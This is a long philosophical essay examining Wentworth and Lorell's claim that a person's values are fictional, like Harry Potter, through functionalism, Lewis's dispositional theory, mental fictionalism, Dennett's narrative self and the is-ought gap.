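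Whether characters need authors depends on what characters are. If they are non-existent objects, they don't need authors. In a game of make-believe, people only need to treat something as a prop, so a carpet can be the sea even though nobody wove it for that purpose. But if storytellers create characters, there can't be a character without a storyteller. Kripke gives the example of Moloch, which readers of the Bible took to be the name of a pagan god. Philologists now think the word was probably an ordinary noun for kings or for human sacrifices. If so, there isn't even a mythical god called Moloch, because nobody made one up. A sceptic could say that values are like Moloch, and that people have read a story into their rewards that isn't there.

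Some artefactualists reply that characters can come into existence by accident, perhaps through what readers do. This would account for Moloch, but it is an awkward account of values. Ana's values might then exist only because someone had described her rewards as if they had a single source, and a psychologist could create them by writing a report.

In their reply in the discussion, Wentworth and Lorell propose instead that a thing's purpose is whatever we can best compress it as having been optimised for, regardless of its actual history. By a similar rule, Ana's rewards could depict a valuation even though nobody designed them to. The rule handles Moloch well, since philologists rejected the god because another reading fitted the text better. But it also has the strange consequence that if a broken printer happened to print a readable story about a boy, the pages would depict him as fully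 as Rowling's depict Harry. Accepting this removes the need for an author, but it also gives up much of what makes Harry different from any other pattern.

### Attractors, numbers and centres of gravity

The same reader also asked how many authors, if any, the Lorenz attractor had. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published its equations in 1963, as a much simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

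dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The numbers x, y and z are the coordinates of a point, and the equations give the rate at which each one changes. From almost any starting position, the point soon approaches the butterfly-shaped figure and circles around its two wings forever without repeating its path. Two points that start very close together soon follow different paths, but both trace out the same figure.

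The reply was that many authors have made symbols of the Lorenz attractor, but none of them could decide what it looked like. Lorenz would have been wrong to draw it with three wings, whereas a novelist can give a dragon three wings without making a mistake. People can also be wrong about whether the attractor exists. For decades the main evidence for it was pictures drawn by computers, until Warwick Tucker proved in 1999 that the equations have one. In both respects it resembles Ana's values more closely than Harry does. However, three constants fix its shape, and nothing about it depends on what happens to anyone.

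Numbers raise the same difficulty in a simpler form, and they also suggest a solution. The number seven is timeless, and nobody invented it or can change it. But *the number of coins in Ana's pocket* may be seven today and five tomorrow. When that happens, a different number describes the pocket, but seven itself has not changed. Ana can be wrong about how many coins she has, and she can find out by counting.

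A valuation is also a mathematical object, a rule that assigns a degree of goodness to each of many things. "Ana's values" could pick out one such rule in the way that "the number of coins in her pocket" picks out a number. She could be wrong about which rule it is, and after she has children the phrase could pick out a different rule, although no rule has changed. Two strangers could share the same values. On this view, values don't need an author, and we don't have to explain how abstract things come into being and change over time.

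Centres of gravity, which Dennett compares with beliefs, have these advantages too. A driver can be wrong about where his lorry's centre of gravity is. Moving the cargo shifts it, but no one can shift it just by deciding that it is somewhere else. It also helps to explain how the lorry will behave, much as Ana's values are supposed to help explain what she will enjoy.

The centre of gravity fits best of these models, though imperfectly. A lorry always has exactly one centre of gravity, but several valuations may suit a person equally well, or none may. Wentworth and Lorell's own example of the pecking order fits better here, because a flock can have a clear order at the top and an unclear one lower down. A lorry also does not depict its centre of gravity, so fiction remains the better comparison for the idea that rewards represent something and can misrepresent it, though novels seldom misrepresent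 their own characters.

Someone who knew the position and weight of every piece of a lorry could work out its centre of gravity exactly. If Ana's values are like a centre of gravity, complete knowledge of the facts behind her rewards would settle what her values are, as far as anything does. Her values would be abstract, as a number or a point is, but there would be no more reason to call them fictional than to call the lorry's centre of gravity fictional. The facts that settle them could all be facts about her brain.

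## Whether values are states of the brain, and how they cause action

If facts about Ana's brain settle what she values, her values may simply be states of her brain. This is the main alternative to the fifth premise of Wentworth and Lorell's argument, which is that her reward signals depict something that is not in the physical world. On this view, her love of solitude is an ordinary psychological state, like her memory of last summer, and her brain stores it much as a phone stores a chess program.

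### Software and hardware

Someone who opened a phone that plays chess would not find an object that was the chess program. The same program can run on a laptop with quite different chips, and a patient person could carry out its instructions with pencil and paper. But the phone needs only its physical circuits, arranged as they are, to play chess.

According to Crane's *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*, the essential claim of functionalism is that a mental state's causes and effects make it the kind of state it is. Hunger, for example, is whatever state results from a lack of food and makes an animal look for some. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam pointed out that an octopus can be hungry although its brain is very different from ours, so hunger can't be one particular type of brain state. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. Hunger can still be physical, because in each animal some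 physical state has these causes and effects.

Similarly, Ana and a stranger could both value solitude even if no group of nerve cells in her brain matched any group in his. This is a good reason not to identify valuing solitude with one type of physical object. But the fifth premise depends on something closer to the claim that Ana's values exist apart from the workings of her brain, and the example gives no reason to think that.

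According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, Lewis's theory of mind reconciled the motives for functionalism with those for the identity theory, on which mental states are brain states. On his view, a word such as "pain" picks out a state by its role, as "the mayor" picks out a person by an office, and scientists can then discover which brain state fills that role. Wentworth and Lorell's second premise also defines values by a role, as whatever people's beliefs about their values are about. A functionalist can accept this premise and add that a brain state fills the role.

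It is harder to say which brain states a person's values are. Activity in some brain regions rises with how much people value a thing, but that activity may represent their estimates of their values rather than the values themselves. The machinery that produces reward signals is a better candidate. If Ana has never tasted a durian, her past rewards contain no evidence about durians, but her brain may already be built so that she would love them. Wentworth and Lorell would probably disagree, because *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* identifies a person's values with what the rewards depict, not with whatever produces them.

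One reader of the essay doubted that we should look for values inside people. He preferred what he called an ecological approach, and gave freedom as an example. He thought freedom was hard to describe as an inner ranking of outcomes, but easy to understand once we notice that a society makes better use of its members' abilities when it lets them make their own decisions. This may explain why free societies prosper, but it doesn't explain what makes it true that one citizen values her freedom while her neighbour would gladly give his up. A difference between their brains could explain that.

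### Values as a structure in the mind

Wentworth and Lorell's description of values fits functionalism. In a September 2024 footnote to *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, they wrote that a person's values are "internal to the human's mind" and called them a high-level cognitive structure. In October, they wrote that values don't represent a physical thing "out in the real world".

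The footnote about Rowling in the October essay counts the pattern in her brain among the things "out in the real world", so the phrase can't mean outside the person's head. If it did, both statements could be true.

Perhaps the cognitive structure is a symbol, and Ana's values are what it stands for. That agrees with the October essay but contradicts the September footnote, which describes the values themselves as the structure.

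The most charitable reading treats the structure as software. Ana's brain realises her love of solitude, but no single piece of tissue is that love, so in that sense it isn't a physical thing. On this reading the two essays agree, but values are no more fictional than a chess program. It is also possible that Wentworth and Lorell hadn't settled the matter. They wrote the September footnote mainly to stop readers from confusing values with choices, statements or feelings of bliss.

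### What Ana would want to want

Lewis described in more detail how facts about value could be facts about psychology. He defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. On his account, to value a thing is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't desires them without valuing them. Conditions are ideal when one imagines the thing as fully as possible. The definition also leaves open who "we" are.

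Lewis's definition of what is good becomes an account of one person's values if we replace "we" with "Ana". She values solitude if she would want to want it after fully imagining it. She can be wrong about whether she values it, since she may never have pictured a month alone in detail. Michael Smith, who took part with Lewis in a 1989 symposium on such theories, notes that someone can accept a definition of this type and still hold that nothing satisfies it. If Ana's wishes kept reversing however fully she imagined the month, there would be no answer to whether she valued solitude.

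The definition depends on what would happen if Ana did something that she may never do. One reader of the October essay found it hard to see how there could be a fact about that. An example in Lewis's later paper *Finkish Dispositions* suggests an answer. A certain disc would cause a sensation of yellow in Lewis if the two came together. This can be true while the disc lies in a drawer, because its surface and his eyes and brain are already such that it would look yellow to him. Lewis believed that other possible worlds exist and that what would have happened depends on the worlds most similar to ours, but what our world is like determines which worlds those are. In the same way, the present state of Ana's brain, together with the laws of nature, could make it true that she would want to want solitude.

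However, we can't always tell whether something has a disposition from what it would do. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who plans to toughen a fragile glass with a spell the instant anything strikes it. The glass is fragile now, although it wouldn't break if struck. According to *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions*, philosophers widely think that counterexamples have refuted the simple view that being fragile just means that the glass would break if struck.

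Ana could be like the glass if she doesn't value solitude now but picturing the cabin for hours would give her a taste for it. Lewis's remedy for the glass is, roughly, to ask what it would do if something struck it and it kept its present inner structure for long enough. For Ana, we would ask what she would want to want if she imagined the month while the relevant part of her brain stayed as it is. This works only if we can tell which part is relevant. Imagining anything changes the brain a little, and some of those changes would show Ana what she already values, while others would give her new values.

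### The questions that Masha asks

Aronowitz argues that part of what people value lies in how they divide up their options. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha's feelings, choices and conscious opinions are now secular. But when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, and when she plans her week, she still separates Shabbat from the other days. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still values parts of her former life.

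The argument relies on a feature of the learning models that many neuroscientists use. In these models, a planner gives a number to each action in each situation, so something first has to divide the world into situations and actions. Aronowitz calls this division a state space. Someone choosing dinner by asking "meat or dairy?" faces a different problem from someone asking "spicy or not?", and may choose a different meal.

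One could object that the division merely reflects values that are stored elsewhere, and Aronowitz accepts that this is true of some artificial agents. Suppose that an engineer builds a machine to escape from hedge mazes quickly. She first decides what it will get rewards for, and then gives it the state space *c* with the highest

value of representation = U(π*c*) − C(*c*)

Here π*c* is a plan that the machine makes using *c*, U(π*c*) is how well the plan can be expected to turn out, and C(*c*) is how much computation using *c* takes. A floor plan may be enough for this machine, but a machine that trims the hedges needs to represent their height. Someone who saw only the two state spaces could probably guess which machine had which job. But the state spaces hold no values of their own, because the engineer derived these spaces from the rewards.

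Aronowitz denies that human state spaces come from current rewards in this way. Language, for example, seems to affect these state spaces. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, while German speakers often use one verb throughout. In a 2018 experiment, Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim asked speakers of both languages to watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it at a change of direction. Aronowitz suggests that old values can survive in a state space because rebuilding it after every change of mind would take a lot of computation. Her argument covers only agents with limited capacity, such as people and other animals. She knows of no study that has looked for past values in people's current state spaces.

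So the evidence shows that something other than current reward shapes how people divide up the world, but not that these divisions are values. A French speaker who notices a change of direction doesn't necessarily care about it. Aronowitz's case of Hamza is more relevant. Hamza always picks the option he thinks is best for birds, but when he buys windows he compares only single and double panes. He knows that the coating matters more to birds, but doesn't think to compare coatings. On the usual view, he values birds fully and plans badly. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent if he consistently overlooked what matters to birds. That is plausible for someone who overlooks it year after year, but one thoughtless purchase looks more like an ordinary lapse.

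If Aronowitz is right, Wentworth and Lorell are wrong to treat the reward stream as normally authoritative about what someone values. Masha, for example, might get no reward from keeping meat and dairy apart. Wentworth and Lorell could answer that her question is only a habit left over from values she has lost. Aronowitz's view is less of a problem for functionalists, because a state space is as much a part of the brain's workings as a reward signal is. They would only have to give up looking for a single component that holds all of Ana's values.

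### A robot that cares about ghosts

Values can be physical even when the things valued don't exist. In *The Pointers Problem*, an earlier essay, Wentworth observes that people care about the world itself and not just their picture of it. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. He argues that people care about latent variables in their models of the world. They infer that there are trees, cars and happy strangers, and some of the things they infer don't exist. He asks what it would take to satisfy a person who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts. Making her believe that the ghosts were happy wouldn't give her what she wanted, which was for them to be happy.

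In the discussion of that essay, Wentworth imagines programming a robot with a utility function and a model of the world. Someone who studied the robot's electronic circuits might attribute different goals to it than someone who studied its machine code. Wentworth still thinks "the utility function I hard-coded into the robot" refers to something unambiguous.

If an engineer programs a robot to make ghosts happy, the function that encodes this goal sits in a memory chip, where the engineer could read or rewrite it. The word "ghost" in the code refers to nothing outside the robot's model. So the robot's valuing is physical even though the ghosts are fictional.

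Suppose the robot can't read its own chip and has to work out its utility function from a stream of scores that the chip produces. It would have beliefs about its values, revise those beliefs as scores came in, and sometimes be mistaken. The scores would also have a compact description. The first four premises of Wentworth and Lorell's argument would be true of the robot, but the fifth would be false, because the robot's beliefs would be about the code in the chip. So if the fifth premise is true of people, some further fact about people must make it true.

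Wentworth and Lorell could reply, correctly, that nobody wrote a utility function into Ana's brain. Evolution may have left her with a brain too messy for any single valuation to describe. That would be a reason to doubt that she has consistent values, but not to call them fictional if she does.

The robot also shows a weakness in the comparison with the squirgle. The program behind the squirgle video may contain a complete description of a squirgle, but it isn't one, because it has no feathery patch or shiny spot. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulation of a pocket calculator really does add, and a valuation is like the calculator in this respect. Harry would need a body to exist, whereas a valuation needs only a mechanism that rates things as it prescribes. If such a mechanism is behind Ana's rewards, it realises her values rather than merely describing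 them in the way the pattern in Rowling's brain describes Harry.

### Whether something fictional could make Ana book a cabin

Ana books a month alone because she values solitude. If this is literally true, it supports a short argument against the fifth premise. Values cause actions, and fictional entities, as opposed to the books and films about them, cause nothing, so values are not fictional entities. Functionalists will like this argument because on their view, as Crane puts it, the reality of mental states depends essentially on their power to cause things. Anyone who wants to keep the comparison with Harry Potter has to explain how Ana's values could matter to what she does.

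One explanation is that Ana's *estimate* of her values causes her actions. Similarly, a child's belief in Father Christmas can cause her to leave out a biscuit for him, even though he doesn't exist. Wentworth likewise writes in *The Pointers Problem* that "behavior depends only on the agent's estimate". When Ana was 70 per cent confident that she valued solitude, she should have booked the cabin whether or not she really valued it, because the truth could affect her calculation only through her confidence.

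Estimates of how desirable an option is can plausibly cause action. Smith argues that deliberation would be pointless if judging an option desirable did nothing to make people want it. Normally the judgement is enough to make them want it, but Smith accepts that the connection can fail. He cites Michael Stocker's observation that tiredness, illness or despair can sap a person's motivation without changing how much good she thinks she could do.

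But this explanation gives the values themselves no role in causing action. Wentworth and Lorell seem unwilling to accept that, since a reader who thought of values as labels invented afterwards was told that they are "(implicitly) involved in the decision making loop". The natural reading is that Ana's values shape her rewards, her rewards shape her estimates, and her estimates shape her choices. Whether values can shape rewards depends on what values are. If they are a summary of her rewards, they can't produce those rewards, just as a table of monthly rainfall can't make it rain. If they are the mechanism that produces the rewards, they do cause her to act, but then they are physical and the fifth premise is false.

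Someone could accept that values cause nothing. Ana could still be wrong about her values, as she could be wrong about last year's total rainfall. But this view rules out a familiar kind of explanation. The woman who tried a new pursuit couldn't say she found it dull because she had never valued it, since her boredom would be one of the facts that her values summarise.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue that a property can explain an event without itself producing it. Suppose someone boils water in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. One molecule struck the glass hard enough to start the crack. The temperature of the water didn't strike anything, but it made it almost certain that some molecule would strike hard enough. If that one had missed, another would have cracked the glass. Jackson and Pettit call explaining the crack by the temperature a program explanation. Ana's love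 of solitude might likewise make it very likely that one sequence of nerve signals or another would lead her to book a cabin.

Jaegwon Kim objected that such a property has no power of its own and only gives us information about the real causes. Even if he is wrong, program explanation doesn't help with fictional values, because the water has to actually be hot, and hot before the flask cracks. Boiling water in a novel doesn't ensure that a real flask will crack, and a love of solitude that Ana's brain didn't realise wouldn't ensure anything about her bookings. A valuation that summarises a lifetime of rewards, including next year's, fails the timing requirement because, unlike the present state of her brain, it isn't in place when Ana picks up the phone.

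On James Woodward's more permissive theory of causation, one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. Turning a barometer's needle by hand doesn't bring rain, so the needle's position doesn't cause rain. Suppose a surgeon secretly altered Ana's reward machinery overnight so that being alone felt bad, but left her beliefs as they were. She would probably still book the cabin in the morning. After a miserable week there, she would be much less likely to book it again. If her values are in that machinery, they have little effect on today's choice and a large one on next year's. The effect can be faster, at least in rats, since the salt-starved rats approached the salt lever before they had tasted any salt while deprived of it.

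This theory also helps explain why we might name Ana's values, rather than the firing of particular cells, as the cause. Ezra Rubenstein's *Proportionality in Causation* (2024) reviews the idea that a good cause is neither too general nor too specific for its effect. In an example by Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. We should say that she pecked because the triangle was red, since she would have pecked at a crimson one too. Ana would have booked the cabin if a few cells had fired differently, but probably not if she had valued crowds.

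The pages of a Harry Potter book affect the reader directly, though the characters might seem to pass the same test. A reader who cries when Dumbledore dies wouldn't have cried if he had lived, but to save him, Rowling would have had to write different pages. The motion of the molecules in the flask makes up the heat of the water, so changing one is a way of changing the other, whereas the pages only describe Dumbledore. Ana's values can be causes in the way that heat is if the workings of her brain make them up, but not if her brain only describes them.

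## The view that all talk of beliefs and desires is a useful fiction

Wentworth and Lorell treat Ana's values as fictional, but her beliefs about those values as real states of her brain. Some philosophers would ask why only the values are fictional, since nobody has seen a belief either. People infer one another's beliefs from words and actions, and Dennett counted beliefs as real because they make behaviour easier to predict. According to mental fictionalism, talk of beliefs and desires is a useful fiction and does not literally describe anyone's inner states.

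In *Mental Fictionalism*, Meg Wallace (2007) offers the view to people who are half persuaded by eliminative materialism, the theory that there are no beliefs or desires and that we should stop talking as if there were. Fictionalism allows someone who finds the arguments for that theory strong to keep saying that Joe believes there is beer in the fridge. Wallace's paper later appeared in the first book on the subject, a 2022 collection also called *Mental Fictionalism*, edited by Tamás Demeter, Ted Parent and Adam Toon. The editors disagree about how the fiction works, and therefore about what it means to say that Ana values honesty.

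### Adding "according to folk psychology"

Wallace reads talk about the mind the way many philosophers read "Harry is a wizard", as if it began with "according to the story". For her, the story is folk psychology, the everyday theory that explains people's actions by their beliefs and desires. She reads "Ana values honesty" as "According to folk psychology, Ana values honesty."

A reader can check a claim about Sherlock Holmes by opening the book, but nobody has written folk psychology down. Wallace replies that a fiction doesn't have to be written, since myths that people pass on by word of mouth are fictions too. A harder problem is that folk psychology is a general theory and has no claims about Ana in particular. Wallace describes a game that could help, in which children pretend that the bicycles in a garage are horses in a corral. The number of real bicycles determines the number of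 imaginary horses, and facts about Ana could likewise determine what is true of her in the fiction. For example, she admits mistakes that nobody would have noticed, and folk psychology includes a rough rule that people who do this value honesty, so it could be true in the fiction that she values honesty.

Wallace thinks her view has an advantage over fictionalism about morality because there is only one folk psychology, whereas moral fictionalists have to choose between rival stories such as Kant's and the utilitarians'. A single folk psychology is plausible for beliefs about beer but less so for values. Barak, whose depression stopped him from doing almost anything for his partner, still sincerely said that he valued the partnership. People who share a folk psychology disagree about whether he was right, so either there are several stories or the one story doesn't settle his case.

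The view has more trouble with explanations of behavior. Wallace wants to keep the claim that Joe ran to the fridge because he believed there was beer in it. She compares it to saying that Jason laughed because Superman got his cape stuck in a phone booth. But Jason laughed because somebody showed or told him the story, whereas Ana can hand back extra change in a shop without anyone telling her a story about honesty at the time. If her love of honesty exists only in a fiction, something else must explain what she did, presumably something in her brain.

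A critic might also object that the same kind of prefix could make sentences about phlogiston true. Wallace accepts this, and says the only relevant difference is that nobody has any use for talk of phlogiston now. Her answer is consistent, but it shows how little one claims by using the prefix. "According to folk psychology, Ana values honesty" could be true even if folk psychology were as mistaken about people as phlogiston theory was about fire.

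### Pretending that there is a notebook in the head

In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, Toon bases his version on make-believe. If we say that George's money troubles are a heavy burden on him, we pretend that he is carrying something heavy, and in doing so say something true about his overdraft and his sleepless nights. Toon thinks we talk about minds in much the same way. Someone who says "Tom believes the train to Exeter departs at 12.03" pretends that Tom has a notebook in his head with the time written in it. She is really asserting that Tom behaves accordingly, for example by hurrying to the platform at 12.02. If he strolled into the waiting room instead, her assertion would be false.

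Toon compares desire to an inner shopping list. Similarly, when we say "Ana values honesty", we could imagine that she has an inner rule book with a line about honesty heavily underlined. Ana has no such book, but she behaves as if she did, and that behavior makes the sentence true.

So Toon takes the sentence to be about Ana, while Wallace takes it to be about what follows from a theory. Toon says it would be misleading to report simply that he denies mental states. He denies that people have representations in their heads, but he accepts that their behaviour has real patterns, and he thinks Ana would have the same mental states if nobody had ever described her. This brings him close to philosophers who identify valuing with living in a certain way, and he shares their difficulty with the almost completely paralysed man, who may value his daughter's visits although he does very little. Toon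 would have to appeal to what the man can still communicate, or to what he would do if he could move.

Demeter also treats talk about the mind as metaphor, but he draws on Donald Davidson's theory that a metaphor has only its literal meaning. A metaphor is usually false, and it works by getting people to notice things. On this theory, "Ana values honesty" does not state facts about her behaviour, though it may lead a listener to watch how she handles awkward questions. This makes it hard to say what Ana gets wrong when she misjudges her values, since every sentence that credits her with a value is equally false. The best available answer is that some metaphors suit her better than others.

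Toon denies that there are inner representations because he thinks the idea makes no sense. He argues that maps and sentences represent things because of social conventions, and no convention governs what happens inside the head. He compares inner representations to the point masses of physics, which are useful although no real object could have all its mass at a single point. This argument is the weakest part of his case. He concedes that scientists might one day define a technical kind of inner representation that needs no conventions, though he doubts that such things would count as beliefs. Wentworth and Lorell could rely on the technical kind. For example, the stored estimate of future reward in temporal-difference learning can be too high regardless of any social convention.

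Toon's critics have also attacked the metaphor of the mind as an inner world, which Toon calls a story "that we cannot avoid telling" in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). Gough (2025), in *Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia*, replies that people avoided it for thousands of years. The characters in the *Iliad* feel pain and make decisions, but Homer spreads this activity over several parts of a person, such as the *thumos* (roughly "spirit") and the *phrenes* (the lungs or midriff), with no single inner space that contains it all. Gough also thinks the metaphor does harm, for instance to how people understand psychiatric illness, and that we should drop it. He admits that this doesn't directly refute Toon's account of particular states such as beliefs. But if Homer's audience could say that Achilles valued honour without imagining an inner world, we can presumably say that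 Ana values honesty without imagining an inner rule book.

*From monkeys to infants* (Foster 2025) raises empirical challenges to mental fictionalism. Toon's view is open to such challenges because he holds that people first had public language and then modelled thoughts on it. If monkeys, or infants who cannot yet speak, keep track of what others know or want, the basic idea of a mind can't have started as a metaphor drawn from speech. Toon could answer that they respond to patterns of behaviour without having the idea of a mind, so the strength of the challenge depends largely on what the experiments show about their understanding.

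### Whether pretending requires a mind

To treat something as a fiction, people apparently have to imagine or make believe that it is true. But imagining and making believe are mental states, so mental fictionalism seems to assume what it denies. Philosophers call this objection cognitive collapse.

A similar objection to eliminative materialism is that nobody can assert the theory without believing it. Eliminative materialists can answer that a future neuroscience will explain assertion without mentioning belief. Toon admits that fictionalists are in a worse position, because pretending is part of what their theory claims, not just something they do when they argue for it.

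Wallace nevertheless gives the eliminativist's answer, which is that what happens in people's brains when they pretend differs from what happens when they speak sincerely, even if words such as "pretend" describe it badly. This answer removes the contradiction, but it relies on a science that doesn't exist yet. Until that science exists, Wallace can explain the difference between a fiction and a mistake only in the vocabulary she regards as fictional.

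Toon argues instead that pretending is a public activity with rules, like putting on a play. His example is an actor at the end of a long tour of *An Inspector Calls* who plays the inspector while reminding himself to collect his children from school. The actor has stopped imagining anything about the inspector, but he is still pretending to be him.

The example shows that pretending doesn't require constant imagining, but the actor seems to need some intention to perform. A sleepwalker who recited the inspector's lines would not be pretending. Toon can reply that the intention is a pattern in behaviour, since the actor would stop if the theatre caught fire and the sleepwalker might not. He has no general theory of pretence or of how language gets its meaning, but he seems right to say that this makes his view incomplete, not incoherent. A later commentary, *Folk psychology as collective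 imagination* (2025), develops his proposal in a similar direction by treating the imagining as a shared practice that can become part of people's habits and surroundings.

### Real beliefs about fictional values

Wentworth and Lorell's argument avoids the objection because it treats beliefs as real and only values as fictional. On their view, Ana really believes that she values honesty. No one has to pretend anything, just as a child who believes in Father Christmas isn't pretending.

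| View | What "Ana values honesty" describes | Ana's belief that she values honesty | What is fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to folk psychology" | What folk psychology implies, given the facts about Ana | Part of the fiction | Beliefs, desires and values |
| Make-believe | How Ana behaves | A pattern in her behaviour | Representations in her head |
| Wentworth and Lorell | What Ana's reward signals depict | A real state of her brain | Her values |

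They could not easily extend their fictionalism to beliefs, because they define values as whatever people's beliefs about their values are about. If those beliefs were fictional too, Ana's values would be a fiction inside a fiction, like the play within *Hamlet*.

It is less clear that Wentworth and Lorell can justify exempting beliefs. If a thing is fictional whenever people can see it only through a screen, Ana's beliefs are fictional too, at least for her friends, who know them only through what she says and does. Their better explanation is that a fictional thing is what a symbol without a physical referent stands for. This exempts beliefs because beliefs are the symbols, but it works only if Ana's brain contains such symbols. Fodor and Dennett disagreed about that, and Toon thinks the idea is incoherent.

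Wentworth and Lorell could answer as functionalists, for whom a belief is any brain state with the right causes and effects. But functionalists can treat Ana's values the same way. Wentworth and Lorell can then hold that beliefs are real and values are fictional only if brains store estimates of a person's values but contain nothing that those estimates describe. This is possible, but nobody has shown it, so treating beliefs differently from values depends on a guess about the brain.

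### Gilbert the robot

One commenter on the essay suggested that a fictionalist should go further and treat the agent itself as fictional, along with everything in its mind, including its values. In his view, the real system is the brain, which is fairly dumb and seeks reward. It has created a conscious story about "itself" because this helps with complicated tasks such as cooperating and planning years ahead. The character in the story can then do very unrewarding things, such as going on hunger strike.

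In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) defends the related view that the self is "a theorist's fiction", an abstract object around which we organise our interpretation of what a person says and does. On this view, the self is not one of the brain's cells, just as a chair's centre of gravity is not one of its atoms.

Dennett uses a thought experiment to answer the objection that fictional characters need authors who are real selves. He imagines a novel-writing machine that prints "Call me Gilbert" and then the story of Gilbert's life. He stipulates that the machine isn't conscious, and its designers haven't planned any particular novel, so no self invented Gilbert. Next he puts the machine on wheels and gives it a television eye. If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert soon gets hit with a bat in the story. If someone locks it in a closet, it calls for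 help, and after its rescue it sends a note signed "Love, Gilbert".

This helps Wentworth and Lorell partly answer readers who ask who wrote the story in a person's rewards. The answer is incomplete because the designers built their machine to produce stories, whereas nobody built the brain to produce rewards that depict something.

Dennett also describes how a character can become more definite. John Updike had written three novels about a man called Rabbit Angstrom. Dennett imagines readers asking Updike for another, about Rabbit's youth, to answer questions the first novel left open. Updike would be inventing the answers, not revealing ones he had kept to himself, and Rabbit would become a more definite character. Dennett thinks people make one another more definite in this way all the time. If a friend asks Ana whether she would lie to comfort a dying aunt, her reply may settle a question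 about her values that had no answer before.

The person asking about someone's values can influence the answer. Dennett discusses Sybil, a patient who seemed to have many personalities. Some psychotherapists told him that she and her eager therapist had innocently made them up together. Dennett came to think this was too sceptical, because in some cases there was good evidence of two or more personalities before treatment. But he accepted that it probably explained the many new ones that typically follow. A counsellor who keeps asking a client what she *really* values may also be helping to create the answer.

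Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, thinks that Dennett makes only partial use of his own comparison between the self and a centre of gravity. Sebo proposes that the self is a centre of psychological gravity, not merely of narrative gravity. Sebo's version seems to suit values better, because someone may dislike lying for years before telling any story about themselves in which honesty matters.

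The hunger striker is a problem for the commenter's version. A character in a story can't refuse real food. If the striker's story about herself keeps her from eating, it partly controls what her body does, so it's no longer obvious that it is only a story.

### Making the story true

In *The Self as Narrator*, Velleman (2009) discusses the idea that people can create themselves, which he admits sounds paradoxical. He agrees with Dennett that we invent the characters in our stories about ourselves, but argues that we really are those characters, because we act to fit the stories.

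Dennett's robot can illustrate the difference. In his example, the story is based on the robot's adventures. Suppose that the robot is also built to act in ways that keep its story accurate, so that when it prints "I am going to the library", it goes there. It would be odd to call the story a novel when the robot telling it also makes it true.

Hiller argues in *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves* that if there are no real selves to begin with, narratives can't bring them into existence. Even if he is right, the part of Velleman's reply that matters for values could still hold, because it requires only a creature whose behaviour responds to what it says about itself.

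Take Ben, who goes to a funeral where everyone praises the dead man's generosity. On the way home he announces that he has realised he values generosity too. Until then he has been rather stingy, and giving has felt like losing something. He starts paying for meals and lending out his car, partly because he thinks of himself as a generous man. A year later, giving feels good, and he says he discovered at the funeral what he had valued all along.

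Ben is wrong by the compression test, because his rewards before the funeral don't fit a valuation that favours generosity. His announcement was false when he made it and became true later, so he partly invented what he claims to have discovered. The people in the swapped-photograph experiments who later chose a face they had first rejected may have done something similar on a small scale.

Ben's belief about his values can change those values, unlike a tourist's belief about the height of a tower, which has no effect on the tower. Suppose that if he thinks of himself as generous, he will give often enough to have a 90 per cent chance of valuing generosity next year. If he thinks of himself as mean, the chance is only 10 per cent. Whichever opinion he adopts is then 90 per cent likely to be right about his values next year, so evidence about his future values can't tell him which to adopt.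 He has to decide on other grounds, such as what he already cares about. If the chances were 90 and 80 per cent instead, he should expect to come to value generosity whichever opinion he adopts.

This limits Wentworth and Lorell's claim that people learn about their values by roughly ordinary reasoning from evidence. Ben can use such reasoning to work out what he valued last year, but it may not be enough to work out what he will value next year, because that depends partly on the conclusion he reaches.

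However, Ben can't make every story about himself come true. He can make "I give generously" true by giving, but "I value generosity" is harder to make true, unless valuing is just a way of acting. The woman who tried a new pursuit also acted out her story about herself, and her boredom showed that it was wrong. Suppose that Ben gives freely for ten years, never complains, and secretly resents every gift. His story that he values generosity is true if his outward behaviour settles the question, but false if what he finds rewarding settles it.

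## Whether values of this kind give anyone a reason to act

Suppose that Ben clearly values generosity. Someone can still ask why he should lend out his car. If Ben answers, "Because I value generosity," he only reports a fact about himself. A man who values cruelty could say the same about cruelty, and few people would agree that this gives him a reason to be cruel.

### From "I value this" to "I should pursue it"

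David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality kept moving from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how. Wentworth and Lorell say that rewards carry evidence across this gap. To test their claim, we can set out the steps for Ana:

1. The shortest description of Ana's rewards ranks solitude highly.
2. So Ana values solitude.
3. So Ana should seek solitude, unless something else matters more.

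If Wentworth and Lorell are right about what values are, step 2 follows from step 1. But both steps describe Ana's psychology, so step 3 doesn't follow without a further premise, such as that people have some reason to pursue whatever they value. More rewards can't establish this premise. If Ana felt good whenever she acted on her values, that would show only that she values acting on them.

Wentworth and Lorell could answer that "should" is always relative to someone's values. In the discussion of *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth writes about what people "should-according-to-their-own-values" do. In this sense, step 3 follows almost trivially from step 2. But etiquette has a "should" of this kind too, as Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972. According to etiquette, people should answer a formal invitation formally, even if they have no reason to care about etiquette. Ana's values are her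 own, but anyone who gives this answer still has to explain why that makes them more binding than etiquette.

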